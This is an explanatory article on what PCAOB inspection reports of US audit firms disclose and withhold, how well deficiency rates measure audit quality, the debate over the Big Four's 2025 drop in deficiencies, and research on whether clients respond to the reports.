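# Whether PCAOB inspection reports inform audit clients and investors

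## What PCAOB inspection reports disclose and withhold

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US body that inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it, appoints its board, and approves its budget. The PCAOB publicly releases a report on every inspection of these firms. Companies might use the reports to choose an auditor, and investors to decide how far to trust a company's accounts. Researchers disagree about whether either group learns anything useful from the reports, and much of the disagreement concerns what the PCAOB discloses and withholds.

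### What an audit is

US law requires every public company to have an outside accounting firm audit its financial statements each year. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy body close to the audit profession, explains in its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) that auditors examine evidence for the amounts in the accounts "on a test basis", so they check samples rather than every transaction. They then give a written opinion on whether the statements are fair, in all material respects, under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US rules for company accounts. At larger companies they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the company's own checks against errors in its accounts.

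Shareholders and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot examine the company's books themselves. The audit committee, the directors who hire and oversee the auditor and can dismiss it, also relies on that opinion.

Investors and audit clients cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one. Outsiders see the audit opinion, which is a few pages of mostly standard wording and nearly always favourable. If a company's accounts are right, a careful audit and a careless one produce the same opinion. The evidence of how careful the audit was is in the auditor's work papers, which outsiders do not see. A careless audit usually comes to light only when the accounts prove wrong and the company has to restate (correct and reissue) them. An audit committee sees more because it meets the auditors, but it has no other firm's files for comparison. PCAOB inspectors read the files at many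 firms, so their reports could be useful.

### From the choice of audits to publication

Under Rule 4003, in the PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in the previous calendar year (an annually inspected firm). It inspects a firm with 100 or fewer at least every three years (a triennially inspected firm). In 2024, PCAOB staff reviewed more than 900 audits at over 230 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025).

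PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm has no say. They choose mostly by risk, favouring audits where they think a material misstatement is more likely. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits by the US arm of one of the four largest audit networks. The inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A "target team", which follows particular topics such as the use of offshore service centres, reviewed the other four. Within each audit, the inspectors examined only some areas, usually the hard ones, such as revenue (in 42 of the 64 audits) and inventory (in 20). The sample therefore leans towards the difficult parts of difficult audits, and the PCAOB warns that it does not represent the firm's work as a whole.

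For each area, the inspectors review the work papers and interview the audit team. They may also talk to the chair of the client's audit committee. In the 545 reports that the PCAOB issued up to the end of 2007, the median fieldwork lasted four days at audit firms with fewer than 100 clients and five months at larger ones (Lennox and Pittman 2010, *Auditing the auditors*).

When inspectors suspect a deficiency, they first discuss it with the firm. If the discussion does not resolve the concern, they set it out in a written comment form, and the firm can respond in writing. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the decision on whether to include a deficiency in the report comes only after that response. Some concerns are presumably dropped at this stage and never disclosed to the public.

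The remaining findings go into a draft report. The firm has 30 days to respond to the draft, and the Board can then adopt it, revise it or send the inspectors back for more work. A majority vote of the Board makes the report final, and the firm, the SEC and state regulators then receive it. Section 104(h) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives the firm another 30 days to ask the SEC to review findings it disputes. Under the SEC's Rule 140, which the agency explained in the Federal Register (2010), the PCAOB may not publish the report until those 30 days have passed, unless the firm consents in writing. If the firm requests a review, the PCAOB normally withholds only the disputed passages. These requests occasionally lead to changes. A notice from the PCAOB (2026) lists a report that it updated because of an SEC determination under the rule.

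All of this argument is confidential, so outsiders look for signs of it in the dates of the reports. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, does this in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The PCAOB's reports on the 2024 inspections of the four largest firms all had the same date. Its reports on their 2025 inspections have three: 21 May 2026 for Deloitte and KPMG, 12 June for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 22 July for Ernst & Young. Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the Board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings, but he admits that he is adding one speculation to another.

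The part of the theory involving an appeal to the SEC looks weak, at least for Ernst & Young. The PCAOB posted that firm's report on 13 August, 22 days after its date, so the firm had apparently waived the rest of its 30 days, which would be odd during an appeal. Kramer also leans towards a dispute before the Board, because an appeal to the SEC normally leaves a redacted report on the PCAOB's website in the meantime, and none appeared. Outsiders cannot check what the firms argued before the Board.

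### What the PCAOB publishes at once

The table below lists the parts of a current report on a large firm. The right-hand column shows what each part contains in the July 2026 report on Ernst & Young.

| Part | Contents | When the public sees it | Ernst & Young, 2025 inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it issued it | At publication | 3 of 64 audits |
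| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | At publication | 8 entries, mostly about paperwork and communication |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on auditor independence | At publication | 105 instances, all of which the firm reported itself |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Only if the firm does not fix them within 12 months | Unknown |
| Appendix A | The firm's response to the draft | At publication, minus confidential passages | Attached |

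Part I.A gets most of the attention. The deficiency rate, just under 5 percent in this report, is the share of inspected audits that appear there. Each audit gets an entry of a paragraph or two, identified by a letter and an industry. "Issuer B", a consumer company, gave its customers sales incentives, which it deducted from revenue, and it had to estimate how much it still owed. Ernst & Young had identified revenue as a fraud risk. In auditing the estimate, the firm relied on one of the company's controls, a review of the figures and the customer budgets behind them. The inspectors found that the auditors had not examined how the company's reviewers judged whether those budgets were reasonable, and had not tested controls over some of the data the reviewers used. The entry cites the paragraphs of the auditing standard that the firm breached, but includes no sums of money and no assessment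 of whether the estimate was wrong.

The PCAOB often cannot determine whether a company's financial statements are misstated, because its inspectors have the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to the company's managers or books. A Part I.A deficiency therefore means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the financial statements may still be sound.

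Research on the reports relies on a distinction between GAAP-deficient and GAAS-deficient reports. In a GAAP-deficient report, the PCAOB finds that the auditor missed a departure from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in a client's financial statements. In a GAAS-deficient report, it finds that the auditor violated generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS), without finding that the client's accounts were wrong. The entry on Issuer B and the other two in that report describe GAAS deficiencies.

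Today's reports do not use the two labels. Their closest equivalent is a class called "audits with an incorrect opinion," which comes first in Part I.A. It covers audits where the inspection led the company to restate its financial statements, or led the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control. The match is rough because a failure of internal control can put an audit in this class even when the financial statements were right. Audits in this class are uncommon. Ernst & Young had 43 audits in Part I.A across its 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections. Four led to a revised opinion on internal control, and one led to a restatement.

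Parts I.B and I.C cover less serious or different matters, though some may concern an audit committee more directly. In six of 59 audits, Ernst & Young had told the audit committee in writing that it had identified no significant deficiencies in the company's controls, even though an audit of this kind gives no assurance of finding them all. Of the 105 instances in which ties between auditors and clients breached independence rules, 73 were investments in audit clients by the firm or its people. The PCAOB cautions against comparing such numbers between firms, which is reasonable because a firm that monitors its staff more closely will find more breaches.

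### The 12-month rule

Part II concerns the firm as a whole. Inspectors look at how the firm promotes and pays its partners, decides which clients to accept, uses the work of foreign affiliates and catches its own mistakes. For most clients this should be the more relevant part, because inspectors review only a small fraction of a large firm's audits, while a flaw in how the firm trains or supervises people could affect any audit.

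Section 104(g) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control system if the firm addresses them, to the Board's satisfaction, within 12 months of the report's date. The firm sends evidence of its fixes to the PCAOB's director of inspections, who makes a recommendation to the Board. If the Board is not satisfied, the firm can ask the SEC for a review. Unless that review succeeds, the PCAOB reissues the report with the criticisms included, as it did with two reports on 1 September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). This rule gives firms a strong motive to fix problems, but readers learn only about the quality control criticisms that firms failed to address.

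Until then, a reader cannot tell whether any criticisms have been withheld. The Part II page in the Ernst & Young report describes the criticisms Part II would contain, "to the extent any are identified". The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young Limited Corp* (2026), on the network's small firm in Panama, contains the same page, word for word.

Publication can come long after the 12 months are up, because the Board must still judge the firm's fixes. In slides for a 2026 discussion, PCAOB staff said this judgement had taken between four months and three years in the past, and proposed a target of four to nine months. In their example, an audit of accounts for the year to December 2024 is inspected between April and August 2025, the report is dated 31 March 2026, and the firm has until 31 March 2027 to fix the problems. If the Board then took three years, the public would not see the criticisms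 until 2030.

### What stays out of the reports

The PCAOB does not name the companies whose audits it inspected. If an audit had findings, the report identifies the company by a letter and an industry, and omits the industry if it would reveal the company's identity. The report leaves out companies whose audits had no findings, so their investors cannot take reassurance from the clean result.

When an audit firm has only one SEC-registered client, anyone who knows who that client is can tell which company's audit the findings concern, even though the report doesn't name it. Of the 545 early reports that Lennox and Pittman studied, 157 concerned such firms. Identification is less certain in the Panama report. That firm was lead auditor for one public company and played a supporting role in six other audits. Its previous inspection, in 2022, covered three audits, including the lead audit,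 and found a Part I.A deficiency in one. A reader could suspect that the deficiency was in the lead audit but could not be sure.

The reports also carry no overall grade. The PCAOB says they are not intended to be "a balanced report card or overall rating tool". Under the older system of peer review, by contrast, one audit firm gave an overall opinion on another. In early reports on firms with at least 100 clients, the PCAOB did not disclose how many audits it had inspected, so readers could not calculate a deficiency rate.

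The law requires only some of these omissions. It restricts disclosure of quality control criticisms and protects confidential information, but section 104 otherwise requires only that reports be published "in appropriate detail". *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a PCAOB speech to investors, acknowledges that the form and content of the reports are mostly up to the PCAOB. Section 104 does not forbid grades, though a grade that took quality control into account might reveal what the section protects. PCAOB staff have suggested a format with a severity scale, but the Board has not adopted it.

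### How late the reports arrive

For reports issued in 2005–2007, Lennox and Pittman found a mean lag of 8.5 months between the end of the inspection and the report, and a median of 7.7. The PCAOB later tried to shorten the wait and made the most progress with its 2024 inspections of the largest firms, publishing those reports on 31 March 2025. Reports on the same firms' 2025 inspections took longer. The PCAOB (2026) announced them, for six firms, on 13 August 2026. In September, the Center for Audit Quality (2026) noted that reports on other annually inspected firms had not yet come out.

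The delay is longer for a reader interested in the accounts, because it runs from the end of the fiscal year. The audits in the Ernst & Young report generally cover fiscal years that ended in 2024. If a company's year ended that December, the report came out more than 19 months later. By then the auditor would normally have finished the following year's audit and started on the one after. The gaps are wider at triennially inspected firms. Until June 2026, the latest public report on the Panama firm covered its 2022 inspection.

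### What a report must do to inform anyone

An inspection report can be accurate without being useful to its readers. It must meet several conditions to inform an audit committee or an investor, and the conditions that are hard to meet differ between readers.

Posting an inspection report online does not mean that anybody reads it. An audit committee's most natural source of information about inspections is its own auditor, but some committees told the PCAOB that their auditors declined to discuss the results, according to FM magazine's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* (2012). Kramer points out that the law allows a firm to tell its clients even the nonpublic findings. He adds that the New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to obtain a yearly report from the auditor on material issues raised in official inquiries.

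Readers must be able to connect the findings with the audit of the company they oversee or own shares in. An audit committee can ask its auditor whether the company is the one labeled "Issuer B" in the report, but an ordinary shareholder has nobody to ask and has to treat the findings as a hint about the audit firm in general.

To inform readers, an inspection report must also contain something they don't already know. On 1 October 2025 Ernst & Young forecast that its coming report would show a deficiency rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). The PCAOB published its own figure ten months later, and it added little for anyone who had believed the firm's forecast. A client whose audit the inspectors criticised may have learned of the criticism even earlier, if the auditor passed on the inspectors' comment form.

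The report also has to arrive before the decision it might affect. For an audit committee, that decision is usually whether to keep the auditor for another year, and for an investor it is the next purchase or sale of shares.

Readers also need a comparison to interpret most findings. A deficiency rate of 5 percent means little without other firms' rates or the same firm's earlier ones. Ernst & Young's rate was 37 percent two years earlier, but the PCAOB cautions that its results "are not necessarily comparable over time or among firms", because the mix of audits changes. This condition is less strict than the others, since an investor who learned that a company's accounts were wrong would not need to know how its auditor ranked.

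Last, the reader has to be able to act on the information. An audit committee can question the auditor, ask for more work or change firms. Changing firms is harder for a big multinational than for a small company because few firms can audit a client that large. The four largest firms already audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the listed market's value. An investor cannot order a better audit, but can sell the shares or, if the company puts the auditor's appointment to a vote, vote against it.

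## How well deficiency counts measure an audit firm's quality

The PCAOB does not grade audit firms, so an audit committee or investor comparing them will probably start with the number of deficiencies in each firm's report or, more often now, the deficiency rate. If these figures are poor measures of quality, it is sensible for clients to ignore them.

### Larger firms get longer lists

The longest lists of deficiencies went to large audit firms, because inspectors reviewed more of their audits and the PCAOB listed every serious defect in each one. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 reports to test whether clients responded to them. The PCAOB listed no deficiencies in 250 of the reports, one in 147, and several in 148. All 11 reports with ten or more deficiencies concerned firms with at least 100 clients. Those firms were unlikely to be the worst auditors, since plenty of earlier research had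 found that large firms do better audits than small ones.

| Public company clients | Reports | Mean audits sampled | Mean deficiencies per report | Deficiencies per audit sampled | Deficiencies per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2–3 | 127 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4–10 | 137 | 3.4 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 11–99 | 102 | 5.9 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 100 or more | 22 | Not disclosed | 10.50 | Unknown | 0.02 |

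(The published table seems to have the last two columns the wrong way round for firms with 2 to 99 clients, because dividing by all of a firm's clients cannot give a larger number than dividing by the ones sampled. The version above switches them back.)

The average report on a firm with 100 or more clients had about 22 times as many deficiencies as the average report on a one-client firm. Lennox and Pittman found that, among firms with fewer than 100 clients, the number of clients no longer had a statistically significant effect on the number of deficiencies once they controlled for the number of audits sampled.

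Dividing the number of deficiencies by the number of audits sampled helps a good deal, since the resulting ratio is nearly flat for firms with two or more clients. Lennox and Pittman still distrusted the ratio, partly because the PCAOB did not then disclose sample sizes at the largest firms, which it has since done. Their other objection, which still holds, is that inspectors may examine an audit more thoroughly when it is the only one they review. This could explain why one-client firms have the highest ratio, but so could worse audits at those firms, and the ratio does not show which explanation is right.

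Dividing deficiencies by the number of clients is worse, because it counts every uninspected audit as free of deficiencies. Suppose two firms each have deficiencies in one audit in three. The first has 3 clients, and inspectors review all three audits and find one deficiency. The second has 27 clients, and inspectors review six audits and find two. Per client, the second firm looks more than four times as good as the first, even though their audits are equally deficient.

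Today's deficiency rate avoids the worst of this, but an audit with five serious deficiencies counts the same as an audit with one.

### Comparing findings with other signs of quality

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they compare inspection findings with other measures that should correlate with it, such as the older peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman found that firms with a bad peer review later had more deficiencies in their PCAOB reports. The two sets of reviewers may not have reached their findings independently, because PCAOB inspectors who expected problems may have looked harder for them. The PCAOB apparently used the peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Of the firms with a past review that it inspected in 2004, 12 percent had received an unfavourable opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none after that.

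*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* (Gunny and Zhang, 2013) measures quality by abnormal accruals, restatements, and the auditor's readiness to issue going concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year. Accruals are the parts of a company's profit that it has booked but not yet received or paid in cash. Many depend on managers' estimates, and unusually large ones can be a sign of manipulated earnings.

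Gunny and Zhang found that, for triennially inspected firms, the reports reflected differences in abnormal accruals, and clients of auditors with reports they classed as "seriously deficient" were more likely to restate. But the reports did not reflect the going concern aspect of audit quality. For annually inspected firms, which include the four that dominate the market, the results conflicted, and Gunny and Zhang concluded that the reports did not distinguish good auditing from bad.

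The type of finding also matters. In a 2007 version of their work, which Lennox and Pittman describe, Gunny and Zhang looked separately at GAAP violations and found lower earnings quality where the PCAOB had disclosed one. So GAAP findings are related to earnings quality, which investors care about, though partly because a GAAP finding is already a finding about a client's accounts.

There is less evidence that GAAS findings track restatements or earnings quality, and most findings in the reports are GAAS findings. Lennox and Pittman cite Hermanson and colleagues, who examined 316 early reports on small firms. The PCAOB disclosed in only 22 of them that an inspection had led a client to restate. Four-fifths of the defects were cases of too little substantive testing, meaning direct checks on amounts and transactions. A simple count gives every defect the same weight.

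Because the reports don't name clients, researchers in studies like these have to link a firm's report to all its clients, even though inspectors didn't review most of their audits. Aobdia, in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), avoided this problem by using two confidential datasets, one of PCAOB findings on individual audits and one of audit firms' internal inspections. Only three of fifteen academic measures of audit quality were significantly associated with both sets of findings.

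In a working paper on the PCAOB data, Aobdia also found that public measures, even taken together, predicted Part I findings poorly. Going concern opinions predicted more findings, even though researchers usually read such opinions as a sign of a tough auditor. A plausible explanation is that struggling companies are harder to audit, which gives inspectors more to find.

This weak agreement may reflect flaws in the academic measures rather than in the inspections, since academics compute their measures from public data without seeing any audit work. People also mean different things by quality. Aobdia defines a good audit as one with enough work to support the opinion, which is close to what a PCAOB inspector checks. Investors mostly want to know whether the accounts were right, and a careless audit of an honest, well-run company does them no visible harm.

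Restatements probably come closest to the measure of audit quality that investors want. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2020) identified 45 kinds of alleged audit failure in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 class actions. Restatements consistently predicted the six most common allegations. That relationship is partly circular, because a restatement often prompts the lawsuit.

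### Three deficient audits out of 64

Even a valid measure needs enough observations. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for the six largest firms, which the table below sets out with a 95 percent confidence interval for 2025. The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, if the inspected audits were a random sample of the firm's work. (The calculation uses Wilson's method, which copes well with small counts.)

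| Firm | 2023 inspection | 2024 inspection | 2025 inspection | 95% interval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) | 2–13% |
| Ernst & Young | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) | 2–13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) | 4–19% |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) | 6–23% |
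| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 20–53% |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) | 19–52% |

KPMG's rate is more than double Ernst & Young's, but the difference is only five audits, and the intervals overlap for much of their length. If the two firms were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five. An audit committee that moved from KPMG to Ernst & Young because of these figures would be relying on weak evidence.

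BDO and Grant Thornton together had 19 deficient audits out of 56, against 20 out of 256 at the Big Four. Luck does not explain that gap, though some of it may come from differences in the companies they audit. Ernst & Young's fall from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years is also far too large to be luck. The deficiency rate can therefore show a large change at one firm or a large gap between groups of firms, but it is not precise enough to rank the Big Four.

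All of this assumes random sampling, and the 12 Ernst & Young audits selected at random are too few to be much use. Even if none of the 12 had been deficient, a firm with deficiencies in 22 percent of its audits would get that result about one time in twenty.

The effect of risk-based selection on the deficiency rate is less clear than the PCAOB's warnings suggest. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 39 percent of randomly selected audits and 40 percent of risk-based selections in 2023 ended up in Part I.A, so selecting by risk barely improved the odds of finding a deficient audit. For 2024, the staff expected 19 percent of random selections and 37 percent of risk-based ones to end up there. The random selections probably number between 50 and 75 audits a year, so part of the change between years may be noise.

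Audit firms may also be able to guess which files the inspectors will want. According to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025), *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, by Daniel Aobdia, Edward Xuejun Li, K. Ramesh and Min Shen, used the SEC's logs of who had opened which company filings between 2007 and 2016 to identify searches from the PCAOB's computers. These searches spiked during inspections of small firms and for a list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB had inspected in 2016, so they were a fair guide to its interest. The researchers then modeled the Big Four's audits using only public information, and the university reports that the model's estimates came close to the actual pattern of searches.

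The model predicts which audits attract inspectors' attention, not what inspectors find in them. A large firm knows much more about its clients than the public does, so it can presumably predict this at least as well, and it could put its best people on the audits most likely to be inspected. Its deficiency rate would then understate the problems in its other audits. The researchers also used transcripts from the trial of David Middendorf, a former KPMG executive, in a case about leaked PCAOB inspection plans. Evidently, at least some people at a large firm thought it was useful to know the plans in advance.

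### The fall from 26 percent to 8

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. In his post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer puts the odds of the 2025 drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The exact odds depend on the statistical test, but chance is not a serious explanation. That leaves better audits, a change in what the inspectors looked at, or a more lenient regulator.

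Kramer accepts that audits may have improved but doubts that they improved this much. A trend line through the 2022–2024 rates gives 17 percent for 2025, and one that leaves out 2022 gives 14. At 14 percent, inspectors would have found about 36 deficient audits among the Big Four's 256, but they found 20, or 8 percent. These trend lines are weak evidence, because the second uses only two points and both leave out the years before 2022. The combined rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Deloitte's rate in 2020 was 4 percent. Compared with those earlier rates, 8 percent is a good but not unheard-of result after a bad spell around the pandemic.

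Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people for its improvement. For the smaller improvement in 2024, PCAOB staff pointed to more work done together on site, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and larger central teams for audit quality. These explanations are all plausible, but none includes an estimate of the effect, and firms have an incentive to say that their spending worked.

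A change in the mix of random and risk-based selections could not have produced the drop. In 2024, audits selected at random at the annually inspected firms were about half as likely to appear in Part I.A as those selected for risk. At that ratio, a 20 percent Part I.A rate would have fallen to roughly 11 percent if the PCAOB had switched to choosing every Big Four audit at random. It made no such switch at Ernst & Young, where it still selected most audits for risk.

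Subtler changes are harder to rule out. Inspectors might have changed what they consider a risky audit, examined easier parts of each audit, or put borderline findings in a less serious part of the report. In the staff figures for 2024, the share of randomly selected audits with a deficiency of any kind rose from 67 to 76 percent, while the share with a deficiency in Part I.A halved. Auditors may have fixed their serious failings and become sloppier about paperwork, or inspectors may have changed which findings they put in Part I.A.

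Kramer suspects the PCAOB of leniency. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Kramer quotes a large law firm's advice that there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. He also notes that the PCAOB published the 2025 results without the staff study and press release that had accompanied the 2024 ones.

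The study came in October 2026, two months after the PCAOB published an 8 percent deficiency rate, and the regulator still had not explained that rate. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, quotes the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying that it was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

The timing counts against one version of Kramer's theory, that the new Board removed findings its staff had proposed. Logothetis and another new member joined in February 2026, but the decline was visible well before then. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported a September 2025 speech in which the acting chair, George Botic, described preliminary results as better than in 2024. A week later, Ernst & Young forecast a deficiency rate under 10 percent, which meant at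 most six deficient audits out of 64. The final number was three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had found by then, the new Board could have removed about three audits from Part I.A, and the rest of the fall from 18 had already happened.

The firm may have expected to win some arguments. The timing also does not rule out that the inspectors themselves affected the results, since they did much of their 2025 work while Congress was debating whether to abolish the PCAOB.

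The results for other firms are a better test of Kramer's worry about favours to the largest and most politically influential firms. By Jha's account of the October report, the deficiency rate at annually inspected US firms outside the global networks fell from 52 percent to 18 percent, a steeper drop than the Big Four's. At small US firms outside the networks, it fell from 53 percent to 32 percent. Both groups have much less political influence than the Big Four, so general leniency fits these drops better than favouritism does. But general leniency should also have helped the global networks' foreign affiliates, which the PCAOB inspects too, and their rate rose from 24 percent to 26 percent. Comparisons between years are less reliable for small firms, because the PCAOB inspects a different set of triennial firms each year.

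Results from other countries also give no sign of a worldwide improvement. In the 2025 survey by IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, regulators reported problems in 35 percent of the audits they inspected, up from 34 percent a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The 2025 fall in deficiencies therefore seems to have occurred mainly at US firms. Either better auditing at those firms or more lenient treatment of domestic firms in general would explain that. Real improvement probably accounts for a good part of the fall, because it began in 2024 under the previous Board, but the public evidence cannot show how much.

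### One restatement in 312 audits

The audit profession has a different complaint, that the deficiency rate, even when it was high, made audits look worse than they were. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. An earlier analysis by the center, which the directors' association NACD cites, covers 4,668 inspected audits at annually inspected US firms from 2009 to 2022. The PCAOB found 1,451 deficient, and 37 led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company reissues past accounts to correct a material error.

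The two figures are almost identical as shares of deficient audits, at 2.5 percent (37 in 1,451) and 2.6 percent (one in 39). In roughly 39 cases out of 40, a Part I.A deficiency did not lead to a restatement of this kind. A 26 percent deficiency rate therefore does not mean a 26 percent chance of wrong accounts.

Inspectors can seldom tell whether accounts are misstated, so inspections did not "confirm" the firms' audit opinions 99 percent of the time, as the NACD article claims. In Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chair Williams criticizes restatements as indicator of audit quality*, Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, pointed out that a company restates only if someone finds the error, and that a poor audit can leave an error undetected until a new auditor arrives. She added that restatements tend to increase when companies change auditors, as one would expect if the old auditor had been missing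 errors. But she conceded that management's own controls may well produce correct accounts even when the auditor is careless.

The center's figures also lack a control group. To know whether a deficiency is a warning sign, a reader would need the restatement rate for inspected audits without a deficiency, including restatements that came years later and were unrelated to the inspection.

The market-wide record on restatements is reassuring, but it does not help resolve the dispute over 2025. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that material restatements have been fairly rare since 2007, below a common benchmark of 5 percent, and have become less common over time. It estimated the market value lost when companies disclosed them at about 0.025 percent of the total. Deficiency rates at the Big Four more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by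 two-thirds. Restatements are too rare, and come too late, to show which of those changes reflected real changes in audit quality.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If the Big Four's deficiency rate fell only because inspectors chose easier audits, it should have stayed about the same among audits selected at random. The easiest evidence for the PCAOB to publish on this would be that random-sample rate for each firm and year. PCAOB staff gave rates for randomly selected audits in 2023 and 2024, but only for all firms combined.

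Inspectors' comment forms would show whether senior PCAOB officials had become more lenient. If inspectors issued as many serious comments per audit as before but fewer appeared in the reports, someone removed them before publication. Outsiders cannot see the forms, but an audit committee can ask its own auditor for them.

More lenient inspection is harder to detect because it would reduce the number of comment forms, just as better audits would. To test for it, the PCAOB could have experienced inspectors grade a mix of files from the 2023 and 2025 inspections to one standard, with the dates and original findings hidden. Audit firms' internal inspections, like those Aobdia used, offer a weaker check because the firms are grading their own work. A similar fall in the firms' own failure rates would still suggest that audits had improved.

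The PCAOB may soon be unable to make these comparisons. Its mostly new Board plans to build inspections around firms' quality control systems rather than individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The PCAOB's discussion slides still include reviews of individual audits, some selected by risk and others at random, but inspectors would start from the firm's own risk assessment when deciding what to examine. A deficiency rate from that programme would not be comparable with the 8 percent.

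## Whether audit firms gain or lose clients after their reports

If companies used inspection reports to choose their auditors, audit firms would tend to gain clients after good reports and lose them after bad ones. Lennox and Pittman tested this on their 545 early reports and found no clear sign of it. When they ran the same test on the older peer reviews, they found that clients did respond. They concluded that the public knew less about differences between audit firms under the PCAOB than it had before. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the contrast between the two tests suggests.

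### Counting clients won and lost

For each report, Lennox and Pittman counted the public company clients that the audit firm gained and lost over the next 12 months, because companies usually appoint their auditor once a year. They counted a change only if the client had dismissed its old auditor, and they left out obvious mergers between audit firms. Careful firms tend to resign from risky clients, which less careful firms then take on, so counting resignations could make it look as if clients were choosing to leave a good firm. Including resignations made no difference to the main results.

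Raw counts would let a few big firms dominate the averages. One firm lost a net 115 clients in a year, while the median firm had no net change. Lennox and Pittman therefore gave each firm a score:

score = ln(1 + clients gained) − ln(1 + clients lost)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. The formula adds one to each count because zero has no logarithm. A positive score means the firm gained more clients than it lost.

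KPMG gained 42 clients and lost 22 in 2025, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup*, which does not limit its count to dismissals. KPMG's score would be ln 43 − ln 23, or about 0.63. A tiny firm that gained one client and lost none would score slightly more, at ln 2 − ln 1, or about 0.69. Most of the reports concerned firms with ten clients or fewer, and only ten concerned the Big Four, so the average scores mostly describe very small firms.

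### Client changes after PCAOB reports

| Deficiencies in the report | Reports | Mean score | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 0.091 | 21% | 11% |
| One | 148 | 0.054 | 20% | 12% |
| Several | 149 | −0.022 | 32% | 34% |

The mean scores fall as the number of deficiencies rises, as expected if clients care about the reports, but none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The largest difference, 0.113, is between firms with no deficiencies and firms with several. A difference that large would occur about one time in twelve even if clients ignored the reports.

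Firms with several deficiencies were the most likely to have a net loss of clients and also the most likely to have a net gain. This is probably an effect of size, since large firms gain and lose more clients and also get longer lists of deficiencies. Among firms whose client numbers changed, 66 percent of those with clean reports grew (53 of 80), compared with 48 percent of those with several deficiencies (48 of 99). A difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in 60. But the largest firms may have been losing clients for reasons unrelated to their reports, so the comparison needs to be adjusted for size.

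Lennox and Pittman made that adjustment with regressions, which also controlled for lawsuits, the firm's last peer review, and its client gains and losses in the year before the report. They measured the report's content by the number of deficiencies, the number per audit sampled, and the number above or below what a statistical model predicted for that firm. They tested each measure against the score and against a simpler outcome, whether the firm grew, shrank or stayed level. All six estimates pointed towards fewer clients after worse reports, but none was statistically significant. The estimates agree partly because they use the same firms and similar measures, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six separate results would be.

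### Checks for severity, disputes, leaks and size

Lennox and Pittman sorted the reports by kind of failure, because a simple count might miss a response if clients cared only about the worst findings. The categories included missed accounting errors, tests the auditor never did, and "pervasive" failures to plan and document the work. None of the five categories predicted client changes. Clients also did not react differently to reports that disclosed restatements or GAAP violations.

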